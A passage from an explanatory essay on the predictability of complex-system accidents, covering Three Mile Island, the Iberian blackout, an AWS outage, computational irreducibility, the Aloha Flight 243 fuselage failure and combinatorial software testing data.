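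Testing would probably not have found the fault, because a test might run a million times without producing the necessary timing. AWS often checks such systems with formal models, which are mathematical descriptions that a computer can search for forbidden states, but it had none for this system. The team built a model afterwards, and it showed that the original design was correct. The code had gradually drifted from that design, so Howard thought a model made at the beginning might not have helped.

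### How the cases compare

| | Three Mile Island | Iberian blackout | AWS outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate failures** | Four, by Perrow's count | Many weaknesses, several of them normal practice | Software defects and an unusual delay |
| **Known beforehand?** | Three of the four | Mostly | Designers had considered old plans, but not such old ones |
| **Had the combination occurred?** | Its main part had, at Davis-Besse | High voltage had disconnected plants, but had not caused a blackout | AWS reports no earlier case |
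| **Time to act** | About two hours | 27 seconds after the Granada disconnection | None before the addresses vanished, then hours |

Only the Iberian blackout was as fast as Perrow's idea of tight coupling suggests, leaving people no time to respond. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. At Three Mile Island, the operators had plenty of time to close a valve but did not know it was open. AWS staff could do nothing about the deletion, but they had hours to limit the disruption that followed.

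### Were these accidents really unforeseen?

In *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins challenged Perrow's account of the 1979 accident by pointing to ignored warnings, including the one from Davis-Besse. An accident that largely repeats an earlier one does not meet Perrow's definition. The manufacturer already had the information that the operators at Three Mile Island needed. A better-run company would have passed it on, and the operators would probably have left the pumps running. On this view, the cause was poor management of a kind that investigators also find behind accidents in much simpler systems, so the accident that inspired Perrow's theory gives no reason to think that complexity makes some accidents unavoidable.

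The usual reply appeals to hindsight bias. Downer argues that, before an accident, nothing distinguishes the small failures that will matter from a million other irregularities in a system that mostly works. Barry Turner made ignored warnings central to the study of disasters, but he also advised against judging decision-makers too harshly with hindsight, as quoted in *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work.

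This reply is persuasive when the warning was one odd reading among thousands, but much less so when somebody picked it out before the accident and correctly explained what would go wrong, as happened with Davis-Besse. The engineer at Babcock & Wilcox identified the mistake operators were likely to make, the conditions in which it would be dangerous, and a cheap remedy. His colleagues may have had many similar memos, but Hopkins still seems right about Three Mile Island. The accident shows that a complex plant can confuse its operators, but it is a poor example of an interaction nobody could have foreseen.

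There were many warnings before the Iberian blackout, but they were vaguer. Technicians had noticed irregularities on the grid as early as January 2025, according to Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026). In February, Red Eléctrica's parent company warned in its annual financial report of a risk of "severe" power cuts linked to the heavy use of renewable energy (The Jakarta Post, 2025). *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025* (Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez, 2026) argues that fully identifying the causes requires studying the preceding days and months.

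None of these warnings described how operators would help to raise the voltage by stopping a swing in power. Bialek says people had overlooked this interaction, although the rise in voltage itself was not unexpected. Albustami and Taha similarly think the minute-by-minute path would have been hard to predict, but that the weaknesses behind it were visible, including the small voltage margins, fixed power factor and manual switching.

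Albustami and Taha built a screening method to find out whether operators could have foreseen the danger, and tested it on a simulated grid that reproduced the mechanism of the blackout. Just before the voltage rose, the method flagged 46 of 74 possible events as dangerous. These included the fall in renewable output that started the collapse and all 33 events that detailed simulation confirmed as dangerous. From such a warning, operators would have known that the grid was fragile, but not which event would make it collapse. The method would also have needed data that operators did not have. In tests on smaller grids, when it had measurements only from the transmission network and not from the plants' side of their transformers, it was inconclusive about the safety of 98% of the plants.

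But reducing the risk of collapse did not require predicting the sequence of events. If Spain's renewable plants had been adjusting how much reactive power they absorbed in response to the voltage, the grid would have been much less likely to collapse, whichever event came first. EPRI notes that Spain had for many years required these plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability, and that the operator planned to start at the end of 2025. The sequence of events was foreseeable only in hindsight, but that does not excuse the decision to leave a known weakness in place for so long.

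Of the three accidents, the AWS outage is the best example of an unforeseen interaction. Nobody is known to have warned about the race between the Enactors. Howard mentions an alarm that identified the cause, but it went off after the failure had begun, among hundreds of others, and the team took 15 minutes to find it. The damage to other services was less surprising. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier failure of the same database that had also disrupted services depending on it. Calling the outage the best example relies on what AWS has chosen to publish. There was no inquiry like those of the Kemeny commission or the European panel, and an outside investigator with access to the company's records might have found an engineer who had worried about old plans.

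### Accidents that did not happen

Investigators studied these systems because the systems had failed, which limits what the cases can show about causes. Perrow complains that accident investigations are "left censored". When investigators find conditions A and B at a plant after an accident, they blame A and B, and nobody looks at the plants that had both conditions and no accident. Some unnoticed condition C may have made the difference.

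The same problem affects arguments about ignored warnings. Suppose investigators study ten accidents and find an ignored warning before each one. If 900 of 1,000 similar plants without accidents also ignored such warnings, only about 1% of the plants that ignored a warning had an accident. If only 50 did, the figure is about 17%, and the warning deserved much more attention. Accident reports alone can't distinguish these two cases, because they don't cover the plants without accidents.

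Davis-Besse is useful partly because it is one of these missing comparisons. The valve stuck and the operators misread the situation, as later happened at Three Mile Island, but the reactor was at low power and the operators found the leak in twenty minutes, compared with two hours at Three Mile Island. Portugal is another. Bialek notes that it required its renewable plants to help control the voltage, and according to ENTSO-E no generators there disconnected until Spain's were already disconnecting in large numbers. Portugal still lost power because its grid was connected to Spain's.

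Spain also had a similar warning that was not followed by a blackout. Euronews' *In the dark* (2025) reported in October 2025 that Red Eléctrica had detected two weeks of abrupt voltage variations and feared another collapse. In 2026 Bialek was still asking when the next one would come. Such variations may usually be harmless, but Spain had also begun to let renewable plants control the voltage, so the warning may have helped prevent a blackout.

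Official records don't help much in finding such near misses. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), an extract from the panel's report reposted by a Spanish legal blog, shows that the swings before the blackout met none of the criteria on Europe's scale for grid incidents. Spain's voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts only violations longer than 30 seconds. If the grid had recovered at that point, neither the swings nor the high voltage would have counted as an incident.

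AWS can better make the comparison. Howard said that the company ran the same directory system in every region and that the race could have happened in any of them. AWS might be able to tell from its logs how often an Enactor had fallen far behind without causing harm, and so whether the outage took an extraordinary coincidence or only a fairly common delay at the wrong moment.

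## Are failures of complex systems unpredictable in principle or only in practice?

The engineer who described the AWS outage thought that a test could run a million times without producing the timing that caused it. That is a practical obstacle, and a cleverer search might overcome it. Some writers on complexity go much further, claiming that the only way to find out what certain systems will do is to let them run, and that no general method can answer some questions about them. If power grids and chemical plants were like that, some of their accidents would be unforeseeable in principle, and better hazard analysis would not help. The claim rests on results about very simple mathematical systems, and not all of it applies to real machines.

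### Weak emergence in the Game of Life

The best known of these systems is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on an endless grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. The only rules are that, at every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell stays alive only if two or three of its neighbours are.

Some patterns in Conway's Game of Life are easy to predict. A square block of four live cells never changes. A "glider" of five live cells cycles through four shapes, moving one cell diagonally every four steps. We can therefore predict that an undisturbed glider will be a million cells further along the diagonal after four million steps, without computing the steps in between.

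The R pentomino also has five live cells, but it spreads irregularly, leaves debris behind and throws off gliders. It settles down after 1,103 steps, when everything except the escaped gliders fits into a rectangle of 51 by 109 cells. People found these figures by applying the rules 1,103 times, and no quicker way is known.

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions (the starting state and anything that enters the system later), but only by simulation. He means that no shortcut exists, not just that nobody has found one, so even a being that could calculate at any speed would have to simulate. His example is the R pentomino, though he admits that he has no proof that it lacks a shortcut, only the evidence that nobody has found one. Some philosophers think the definition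 describes only a limit on knowledge, an objection that *Strengthening Weak Emergence* tries to answer.

Who is right makes little difference for hazards, because weakly emergent behaviour is predictable in principle on either view. An accurate simulation that runs faster than the real system would show a failure before it happened. External conditions are a bigger problem because, as Bedau points out, predicting an open system requires knowing every accidental outside influence in advance. Engineers could have foreseen the AWS outage by simulation only if they had included an Enactor that fell extremely far behind, which they had not imagined.

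### Why there may be no shortcut

Much of physics consists of shortcuts, such as calculating where a planet will be in a century without following it day by day. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) treated physical processes as computations and argued that many allow no such shortcut. He called this computational irreducibility, meaning that no method gives the outcome with less work than running the process.

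Many of his examples are simpler than Life. An elementary cellular automaton is a single row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Under Rule 110, a cell becomes 0 if all three cells are 1, or if the cell and its right-hand neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it becomes 1.

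In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that the cellular automaton Rule 110 is universal, meaning that, given the right starting row, it can carry out any computation a computer can. Conway's Game of Life is universal too, because streams of gliders can act as the signals in logic circuits. A method that could always predict Rule 110 quickly would therefore speed up every other computation, and computer scientists have proved that some computations allow no large speed-up.

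The halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936, also applies to universal systems. The problem is to find one procedure that determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a second program that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. The second program would run forever if the checker returned "stops", and stop if the checker returned "runs forever". When the second program is given its own text, whatever the checker returns about it is wrong, so no checker can be right about every program.

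Because Conway's Game of Life can run any program, no procedure can determine for every starting pattern whether it will settle down. If a pattern does settle, a long enough simulation will show it, but if it doesn't, simulation alone can never rule out that it will settle later.

Rice's theorem extends this result from stopping to any property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack. For example, a checker that could always determine whether a control program would open a valve that should stay shut could also solve the halting problem. If we take any program that leaves the valve alone and add a last instruction that opens it, the new program opens the valve if and only if the original program stops.

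### From theorems to machines

Hazard analysis is still possible under Rice's theorem, which only rules out a procedure that works for every program. An engineer needs an answer about one design and can often get it, just as anybody can see that the block in Life never changes. Engineers can also decline to build what they cannot analyse. The theorem allows a checker that returns either "safe" or "don't know" and is always right when it returns "safe". A company can use such a checker and reject every design that gets "don't know". It will reject some safe designs this way, but it will not build a dangerous one.

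The proofs also require unlimited memory and time, which real systems lack. On a closed grid of 10 by 10 cells, Life has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A state must eventually recur, after which the grid repeats itself. Every question about its future is therefore decidable in principle, though a computer that went through a billion states a second would need about 40 trillion years to cover them all. Safety questions also usually cover a limited period, such as whether a plant will reach a hazardous state during its 40-year life.

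It is also unclear how many real systems are computationally irreducible. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026), which applies Wolfram's ideas to the regulation of quantum technology, cautions that nobody has shown that regulatory systems are irreducible. The same caution seems right for power grids and reactors, because people have found shortcuts for predicting many other systems that were complicated and once hard to predict.

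### Impossible or just expensive?

The difference between an undecidable problem and one that takes too much computation is important because the amount of computation needed can fall. Suppose a control system consists of on-off switches, and an engineer wants to know whether any combination of settings would open the wrong valve. With n switches there are 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra switch doubles the work of checking them all. Computer scientists call this kind of question the satisfiability problem. In its standard form, 3-SAT, the task is to find settings that meet a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches.

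Many computer scientists long assumed that the worst cases of 3-SAT take exponential time to solve by any method. They used this assumption, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to argue that many other problems are hard too. In October 2026 a model from the AI company OpenAI refuted it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Another AI company, Anthropic, published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Arguments that relied on the hypothesis have lost that support, including any argument that a complete search for dangerous combinations must take exponential time because 3-SAT does.

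Such a search could still be far too slow. A running time of 2^√n, for example, grows more slowly than any exponential. With 100 switches, it gives about a thousand steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for checking every combination. But with 10,000 switches, it also gives about 10³⁰ steps. No one knows whether 3-SAT can be solved in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n, such as n³. This is the P versus NP question. No one has found a fast general search for dangerous combinations or proved that none can exist.

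### Predicting less than everything

Safety rarely depends on the exact state of every part. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of the air in a room. The motion of its molecules is extremely complicated, but its pressure, volume and temperature obey the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, so someone who cares only about the pressure doesn't need to track the molecules. The paper's conclusion that irreducibility only reflects a failure to identify the right variables goes too far, because the universality of Rule 110 is a theorem and remains true even when somebody finds a useful summary.

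In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for similar summaries of the 256 elementary rules. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single cell that recorded something about it, a method physicists call coarse-graining. A summary succeeded only if it had an exact rule of its own, so that running the original rule for N steps and then summarising gave the same row as summarising first and running the new rule for one step.

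Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and wrote a 1 for a group only if all three cells were 1. The summary follows Rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both neighbours are 1, so solid stretches of 1s shrink steadily from both ends. Their second paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), summarised Rule 184, a simple model of cars on a one-lane road, by recording only how many cars each pair of cells held. This summary distinguishes empty road, flowing traffic and jams, and has its own rule for how they move.

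Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automata. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants, such as mirror images. The two suspected that they had failed on these only for lack of computing power, and argued that almost every cellular automaton has a simpler description on a large enough scale.

Finding these summaries once took far more computation than it does now. Blocks of seven cells have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible summaries, and in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) estimated that trying them all at a thousand a second would take 10²⁷ years. Their method built each summary piece by piece and abandoned it at the first contradiction, which eliminated huge numbers of candidates at once. It completed the search on an ordinary laptop and, across all block sizes, found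 56 coarse-grainings that the earlier work had missed.

The figure of 240 slightly overstates the success, because some of the summaries contain almost no information. Rule 110 reduces to Rule 0, under which every cell immediately becomes 0. Israeli and Goldenfeld call these dynamics trivial. Song and Grochow explain that a reduction to Rule 0 means only that some block of cells never appears after the start. For Rule 110, one such block is 01010.

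In Rule 110, the pattern 01010 never appears from the first step onward. This is almost worthless for forecasting the system, but it is exactly what a safety engineer would want to know if 01010 were the hazardous state. The proof takes only 128 checks, because the next values of five cells depend on seven cells, and none of the 128 possible combinations of those seven produces 01010. These checks cover rows of any length at every step, although other questions about the future of Rule 110 are undecidable.

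Coarse-graining helps with safety only if the summary keeps whatever could cause harm. The summary of Rule 146 leaves out isolated 1s, so it would be useless if an isolated 1 stood for a spark. People also have to find the summary, and they may not be able to derive it from the rules for the parts. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (Schmickl, 2022) reports that simple large-scale models of the Game of Life predicted well once fitted to simulations, while a model built up from the cell rules failed. For a power grid, the equivalent of those simulations would be years of operating records, in which the states that matter most for safety may hardly appear.

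### Bounds without predictions

In every Life pattern, however hard its future is to predict, influence also spreads by at most one cell per step, because a cell's next state depends only on itself and its immediate neighbours. Somebody can therefore protect a block for 1,000 steps by keeping every other live cell more than 1,000 cells away, without knowing anything about what the other patterns will do.

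The bound can be very loose. The R pentomino starts inside a square of 3 by 3 cells, so after 1,103 steps it must lie within a square of 2,209 by 2,209, or about 4.9 million cells. Its debris occupies a rectangle of only about 5,600 cells, and even its gliders travel at a quarter of the maximum speed. Someone who relied on the bound would leave far more room than necessary. Protection that does not depend on a forecast often has this drawback.

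Distance in Life gives the block time, as slack does in Perrow's loosely coupled systems, but it does not protect the block forever. For longer protection a player could add an "eater", a pattern that destroys gliders, but this relies on knowing that nothing except gliders will arrive, which the distance bound does not require.

Program verification uses bounds in a similar way. A programmer picks a condition, then shows that it is true at the start and that no step of the program can make it false. For example, suppose a program starts with a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd. Whether this reaches 1 from every starting number is a notoriously hard question. But a one-line proof shows that the program never reaches zero, because half of a positive even number is positive, and so is three times a positive number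 plus one. Similarly, engineers can prove that a signalling program never shows green to two trains on a collision course, without predicting which trains will come.

Physical bounds can be even simpler. A tank that holds ten tonnes of a toxic liquid cannot release eleven tonnes of it, no matter how many valves and alarms fail or in what order.

The strongest reply to the claim that complex systems are unpredictable in principle is that a protection can stop a failure nobody foresaw. This also weakens Perrow's argument. He may be right that failures will interact in ways nobody anticipated, but it does not follow that they will get past every protection. If the AWS software had made it impossible to delete a plan that was in use, the addresses would probably have stayed in place however late the slow Enactor was, even if nobody had imagined the race condition.

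Somebody would have had to think of that condition, though, and make sure the running code obeyed it. At AWS, the code had drifted from a correct design. Life has no such gap between design and operation, because its rules are the whole system. In a single step, a cell can affect nothing beyond its eight neighbours. On the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, by contrast, oil reached the engine room by a route nobody had planned. Limits on how far trouble can spread can be worked out only if every route is known, and hidden routes in a machine are what Perrow means by interactive complexity.

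### When the model is wrong: Aloha Airlines Flight 243

A bound can also fail in a part that is not complex. On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands, had just climbed to 24,000 feet when an 18-foot strip of its fuselage tore away. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. Downer uses the accident to argue for a different limit on foresight, which comes from the knowledge engineers use rather than the number of interactions.

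Boeing's engineers had designed the aircraft to limit this kind of damage. Metal strips called tear straps divided the skin into small panels. A crack that reached a strap was meant to change direction, so that the skin would flap open around one panel and let the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, so nobody had to predict where a crack would start as long as inspectors found it before it grew longer than that.

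There was good evidence for the bound. The engineers expected the largest tears to come from a broken engine blade, so they cut into a pressurised section of fuselage with two 15-inch blades, and the skin flapped open as planned. To test for metal fatigue, they pressurised and depressurised another section 150,000 times, twice as many as the aircraft's intended lifetime required, and no major cracks appeared.

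The Aloha aircraft differed critically from the fuselage section in Boeing's fatigue test, which was new, properly bonded and dry. The aircraft was 19 years old, and the glue between the overlapping sheets of its skin had bonded badly. Salt water seeped into the gaps, corroded the metal and put extra stress on the rivets. Cracks almost too small to see formed around the holes in a row of rivets, then suddenly joined into a single crack longer than 40 inches, which the tear straps could not stop.

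Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one that happens because an engineering belief turns out to be false, although people had good reasons to hold it. He thinks such accidents are unavoidable because no test can reproduce every condition a machine will operate in. Engineers have to choose which conditions to include, and they base that choice on their existing theories. Boeing's engineers counted pressure cycles in their fatigue test because they believed these largely determined how fast a fuselage wore out. A test designed around that belief was unlikely to reveal that corrosion and bad glue could matter just as much.

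In Perrow's terms, Flight 243 was a component failure accident because one structure gave way from a familiar cause. Perrow considers such accidents preventable, but Downer disagrees. He expects epistemic accidents mostly in new kinds of technology, whether or not they are complex, and he expects them to recur until someone finds the false belief behind them. For example, two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months in 1954 because stress had concentrated at the corners of their square windows. Investigators could not determine the cause of the first crash because the wreckage was in the sea. Once people find the cause, they can correct the belief for every aircraft of that type. Downer reported in 2010 that there had been no other accident like Flight 243.

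Whether the Flight 243 accident itself was unforeseeable is open to dispute. The US accident investigators blamed the airline's maintenance, though the airline replied that it had complied with every requirement. The industry already knew that flaws in some early 737s made their skin crack. Somebody could have thought of testing a badly bonded fuselage in salt water. If so, analysis could have revealed the hazard in principle, but there were too many possible tests to identify the right one easily. Downer answers that a truly representative test would have needed hundreds of aircraft and several decades.

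He adds that his argument does not depend on this case. If even the best-supported beliefs can be false, and false beliefs cause some accidents, then epistemic accidents must exist. That seems right, but like Perrow's argument it does not show how often they happen. Some bounds are also less doubtful than others. The 40-inch limit depended on a theory of how cracks grow in ageing aluminium, which engineers regarded as inexact. The limit on what can leak from a ten-tonne tank depends on little more than the tank's size. Engineers should prefer bounds that rest on fewer assumptions when they have a choice.

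### How anyone can know that a system is safe

*Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) develops this into an argument about technologies that must not fail. Downer now calls the accidents "rational" because they come from rationally held beliefs, and because it is rational to expect some of them. *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* (Downer, 2024) explains why the difficulty grows with the reliability that people demand. To build a system that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to understand everything significant that happens to it in 10,000 hours. For one failure in 100,000 hours, they also have to understand conditions that are ten times rarer. With each such increase, their tests and models are more likely to have left out something that matters.

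Downer puts the record of airliners' critical systems at better than one failure in a billion hours. No manufacturer could demonstrate that by testing, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours of operation without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years. A manufacturer can calculate the figure much sooner, but its accuracy then depends on whether the model behind the calculation is true.

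Airliners did become that reliable, but Downer argues that analysis and testing took the industry only part of the way. Manufacturers achieved the rest by spending decades investigating crashes and near misses and correcting whatever their models had left out. They also changed their designs slowly and held back from attractive new materials, so that lessons from old aircraft still applied to new ones. He contrasts this with the door plug that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, apparently because somebody had not fitted the bolts. Ordinary checks should have caught that error, which did not stem from a gap in engineering knowledge.

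If Downer is right, the limit he describes is real, but experience of failure can move it. Some industries can get much more of that experience than others. He had already argued in *The Aviation Paradox* (2016) that people can know how safe jetliners are but not how safe reactors are. Four hundred reactors running without a break would take about 285 years to accumulate a billion operating hours, and few people would accept nuclear equivalents of the accidents from which the aviation industry learned.

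## How many conditions have to combine before a system fails?

Perrow's argument relies heavily on the number of ways small failures can combine, which is in the billions in Downer's version. But if most failures need only two or three particular conditions to coincide, analysts can skip larger combinations and have far fewer to check. Researchers have mostly studied this in software, because bug reports often record exactly which conditions made a program fail.

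### Testing many combinations at once

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs that can each have ten values. That makes 10²⁰ possible combinations, and a computer running a million tests a second would need about three million years to try them all.

Now suppose that no fault in the device depends on more than four inputs. The testers then only need every setting of every group of four inputs to appear in at least one test:

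- **Ways to choose 4 inputs out of 20:** 4,845
- **Settings for each group of four:** 10⁴ = 10,000
- **Settings to cover:** 4,845 × 10,000 = 48,450,000

Each test gives a value to all 20 inputs, so it covers one setting for each of the 4,845 groups. If no two tests overlapped, 10,000 would be enough. Some overlap is unavoidable, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 would be needed in practice, which a computer can easily handle.

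Mathematicians call such a set of tests a covering array. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) give a small example for ten on-off settings in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST. These settings have 1,024 possible combinations, but 13 tests are enough to cover every combination of any three settings. In general, the number of tests grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of inputs, v is the number of values each can have, and t is the size of the combinations. Adding inputs therefore adds few tests, but raising t by one multiplies the number of tests by roughly v. For the device with 20 inputs, covering every group of six would take at least a million tests.

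Conventional tests can miss many combinations of settings. NIST found that such tests of one spacecraft's control software had covered 94% of the possible two-variable combinations but only 67% of the four-variable combinations.

This works for settings because a tester can change all of them in the same test, but it works much less well for broken parts. In the earlier example of a hundred valves, a covering array that treated "stuck open" and "stuck closed" as two of three possible settings would leave about two-thirds of the valves stuck in a typical test. The plant would fail every time, and nobody would learn which three valves were dangerous together. Engineers who inject faults therefore have to combine them a few at a time.

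### How many conditions software failures needed

Nobody can know in advance how many inputs the faults in a new program will depend on, so Kuhn and colleagues looked at past failures. The oldest data come from 15 years of American medical device recalls. Of 342 recalls involving software, only 109 had records detailed enough to show what made the device fail. Testing every pair of settings could have found 97% of those faults. Three depended on more than two conditions, and the most complicated depended on four. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes a two-condition case in which a device failed if its altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres a minute.

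Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data, along with earlier counts for the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. No failure needed more than six conditions. Some of the higher counts may be overestimates, because the researchers made cautious assumptions when a report left unclear whether a condition was necessary.

The 2010 guide puts these figures beside two later sets. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions:

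| Conditions | Medical devices | NASA system | Browser | Server | Network security | Aircraft collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 68 | 29 | 42 | 17 | not reported |
| 2 | 97 | 93 | 76 | 70 | 62 | 53 |
| 3 | 99 | 98 | 95 | 89 | 87 | 74 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 98 | 89 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last column is weaker evidence than the others because researchers had planted those faults, according to NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*. The guide also covers 3,045 flaws that let an attacker put a system out of service. One condition was enough to trigger 93% of them, and none needed more than three.

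Kuhn, Simos and Kacker (2019), in *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems*, extended the comparison to ten data sets and still found no failure involving more than six conditions. NIST now bases this finding on thousands of failure reports. One or two conditions cause most failures, and larger combinations cause progressively fewer, a pattern NIST calls the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends testing combinations of four to six conditions, but warns that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

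The way people write programs may explain the rule. The 2010 guide counts the variables in 7,685 decision points in aircraft software, which are places where a condition determines what the program does next. About 74% involved a single variable and 99% involved four or fewer, although one involved 19. *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2016) combines assumptions about these decision points with assumptions about which combinations testers have already tried, and the resulting model closely matches the failure data.

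In the medical devices, which were already on sale, 97% of failures needed no more than two conditions, compared with 93% in the NASA system, which was still in development. This does not fit the expectation that testing removes the simplest faults first, so that the faults left in a mature system need more conditions.

One experiment used test results instead of failure reports. NIST had written 36,626 tests for the way web browsers handle events such as mouse clicks, covering every combination of a chosen set of values. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker checked how many of these tests NIST could have left out. Covering every pair of values took 702 tests and found 27 failures. Covering every three took 1,342 tests and found no more, but covering every four took 1,818 tests and found all 72. Stopping at three would have saved 476 tests and missed 45 failures.

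### Failures of large distributed systems

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied systems more like the one that failed at AWS. They randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used programs for storing or processing data across many machines. For each failure, they worked out the fewest events that could produce it. An event might be starting a service, writing to a file or losing contact with a machine.

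A single event was enough to trigger 23% of the failures, while 50% required two events, 17% required three, and 10% required four or more. These programs usually run on a very large number of machines, but three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of the failures.

In one failure, three routine steps combined to leave data on a single machine, where one breakdown could destroy it. A user uploaded the data, the user then added to it, and an operator started another machine. The first machine gave the data a new version number after the addition, but the queue of data waiting to be copied still listed the old number. When the system tried to copy the data to the new machine, the first machine rejected the request because the numbers did not match. Testers had surely tried each of the three steps many times.

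Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they cut off all or most users. In 92% of these, the software correctly signalled an error that need not have been serious, but the code for handling it then made things worse. Bad error handling contributed to only 25% of the other failures.

Many of the mistakes were elementary. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code only recorded the error, shut everything down in response to the wrong kind of error, or contained a programmer's note to finish it later. One unfinished piece of code left jobs hanging across a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23%, any test that ran the error-handling code would have exposed the problem.

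A further 34% were harder to anticipate. For example, a machine with faulty memory wrongly reported almost every block of data it read as corrupt. The central machine accepted these reports without checking them and marked the data as lost for everyone. As in Perrow's examples, a protection against one kind of failure caused a worse one.

These catastrophes support Perrow's view that a small fault becomes dangerous when it meets a flaw in the protection. But Yuan and colleagues found a way to look for the flaw without predicting the fault. A programmer can search a program for every piece of error-handling code and test each one directly. One of the five systems, a file system called HDFS, had 2,652 pieces, which is a lot of work to test, but the list is complete. The researchers also wrote a checker for the three elementary mistakes. It took less than 15 seconds per system, found 121 new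 bugs in nine systems, and could have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures in the four programs it could analyze.

### What the counts leave out

A covering array covers combinations of values but does not cover the order in which things happen. Yuan and colleagues found that order mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one event. Testers can partly fix this by covering every order of a few events at a time. For example, six pieces of equipment can be connected in 720 orders, but Kuhn and colleagues show ten tests that together include every order of any three.

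Timing is harder to control. About a quarter of the failures in Yuan's sample did not happen every time, even with the right events in the right order. *How do bugs surface?* (Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2016) used 666 bug reports from two applications to examine how the workload and environment helped to expose each bug. *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* (Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, 2016) found that bugs with such indirect causes tend to need more conditions than ordinary ones. Combinatorial tests can find them only if the indirect causes are present during testing. The AWS outage needed only a few conditions, but one was an extreme delay that an ordinary test would not have produced.

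Testers also have to choose which values to try. An input such as a temperature may have billions of possible values, so testers divide them into a few groups and assume that all the values in a group have the same effect. AWS's designers had in effect grouped all out-of-date plans together and assumed they were harmless.

*An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (Ahmed, Enoiu and colleagues, 2020) reports a less encouraging result, which poor grouping of input values may explain. The study used 1,368 faulty versions of 37 train-control programs, each version with one small change. Tests that covered every pair of inputs caught an average of 52% of a program's faults, and tests that covered every set of four caught only 61%. The four-input tests also left an average of about 12% of a program's branches untried. According to NIST, a shortfall like that means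 that testers should choose different values or cover larger combinations. The programs also contain timers, so some faults may have depended on when an input changed. The missed faults therefore may not have needed five or more conditions, but the result shows that tests covering every set of four inputs can still miss many faults.

The failure reports have a different weakness because they include only failures that happened and that somebody could explain. More than two-thirds of the medical recalls lacked enough detail, and complicated failures are probably the hardest to explain. Large combinations also take longer to occur. Suppose each condition is present in one run out of ten, independently of the others. Two particular conditions will coincide about once in 100 runs, and seven about once in ten million. If a program has one fault that needs two conditions and a thousand faults that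 each need seven, 1,000 runs will almost certainly reveal the first fault but have only about a one in ten chance of revealing any of the others. In most software, such rare failures do too little total harm to matter much, but they matter more if one of them could destroy a reactor.

Finally, a test is useful only if somebody can tell whether the result is right. A crash is obvious, and programmers can add automatic checks for other errors. Kuhn and colleagues report that such checks could find 80% to 90% of the errors in one smart card project. But the checks come from the same people who wrote the specification, so they can miss mistakes in the specification itself. The anti-theft device that disabled rental cars on ferries would have passed a test for whether it responded to movement with the engine off.

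### Are there too many combinations to examine?

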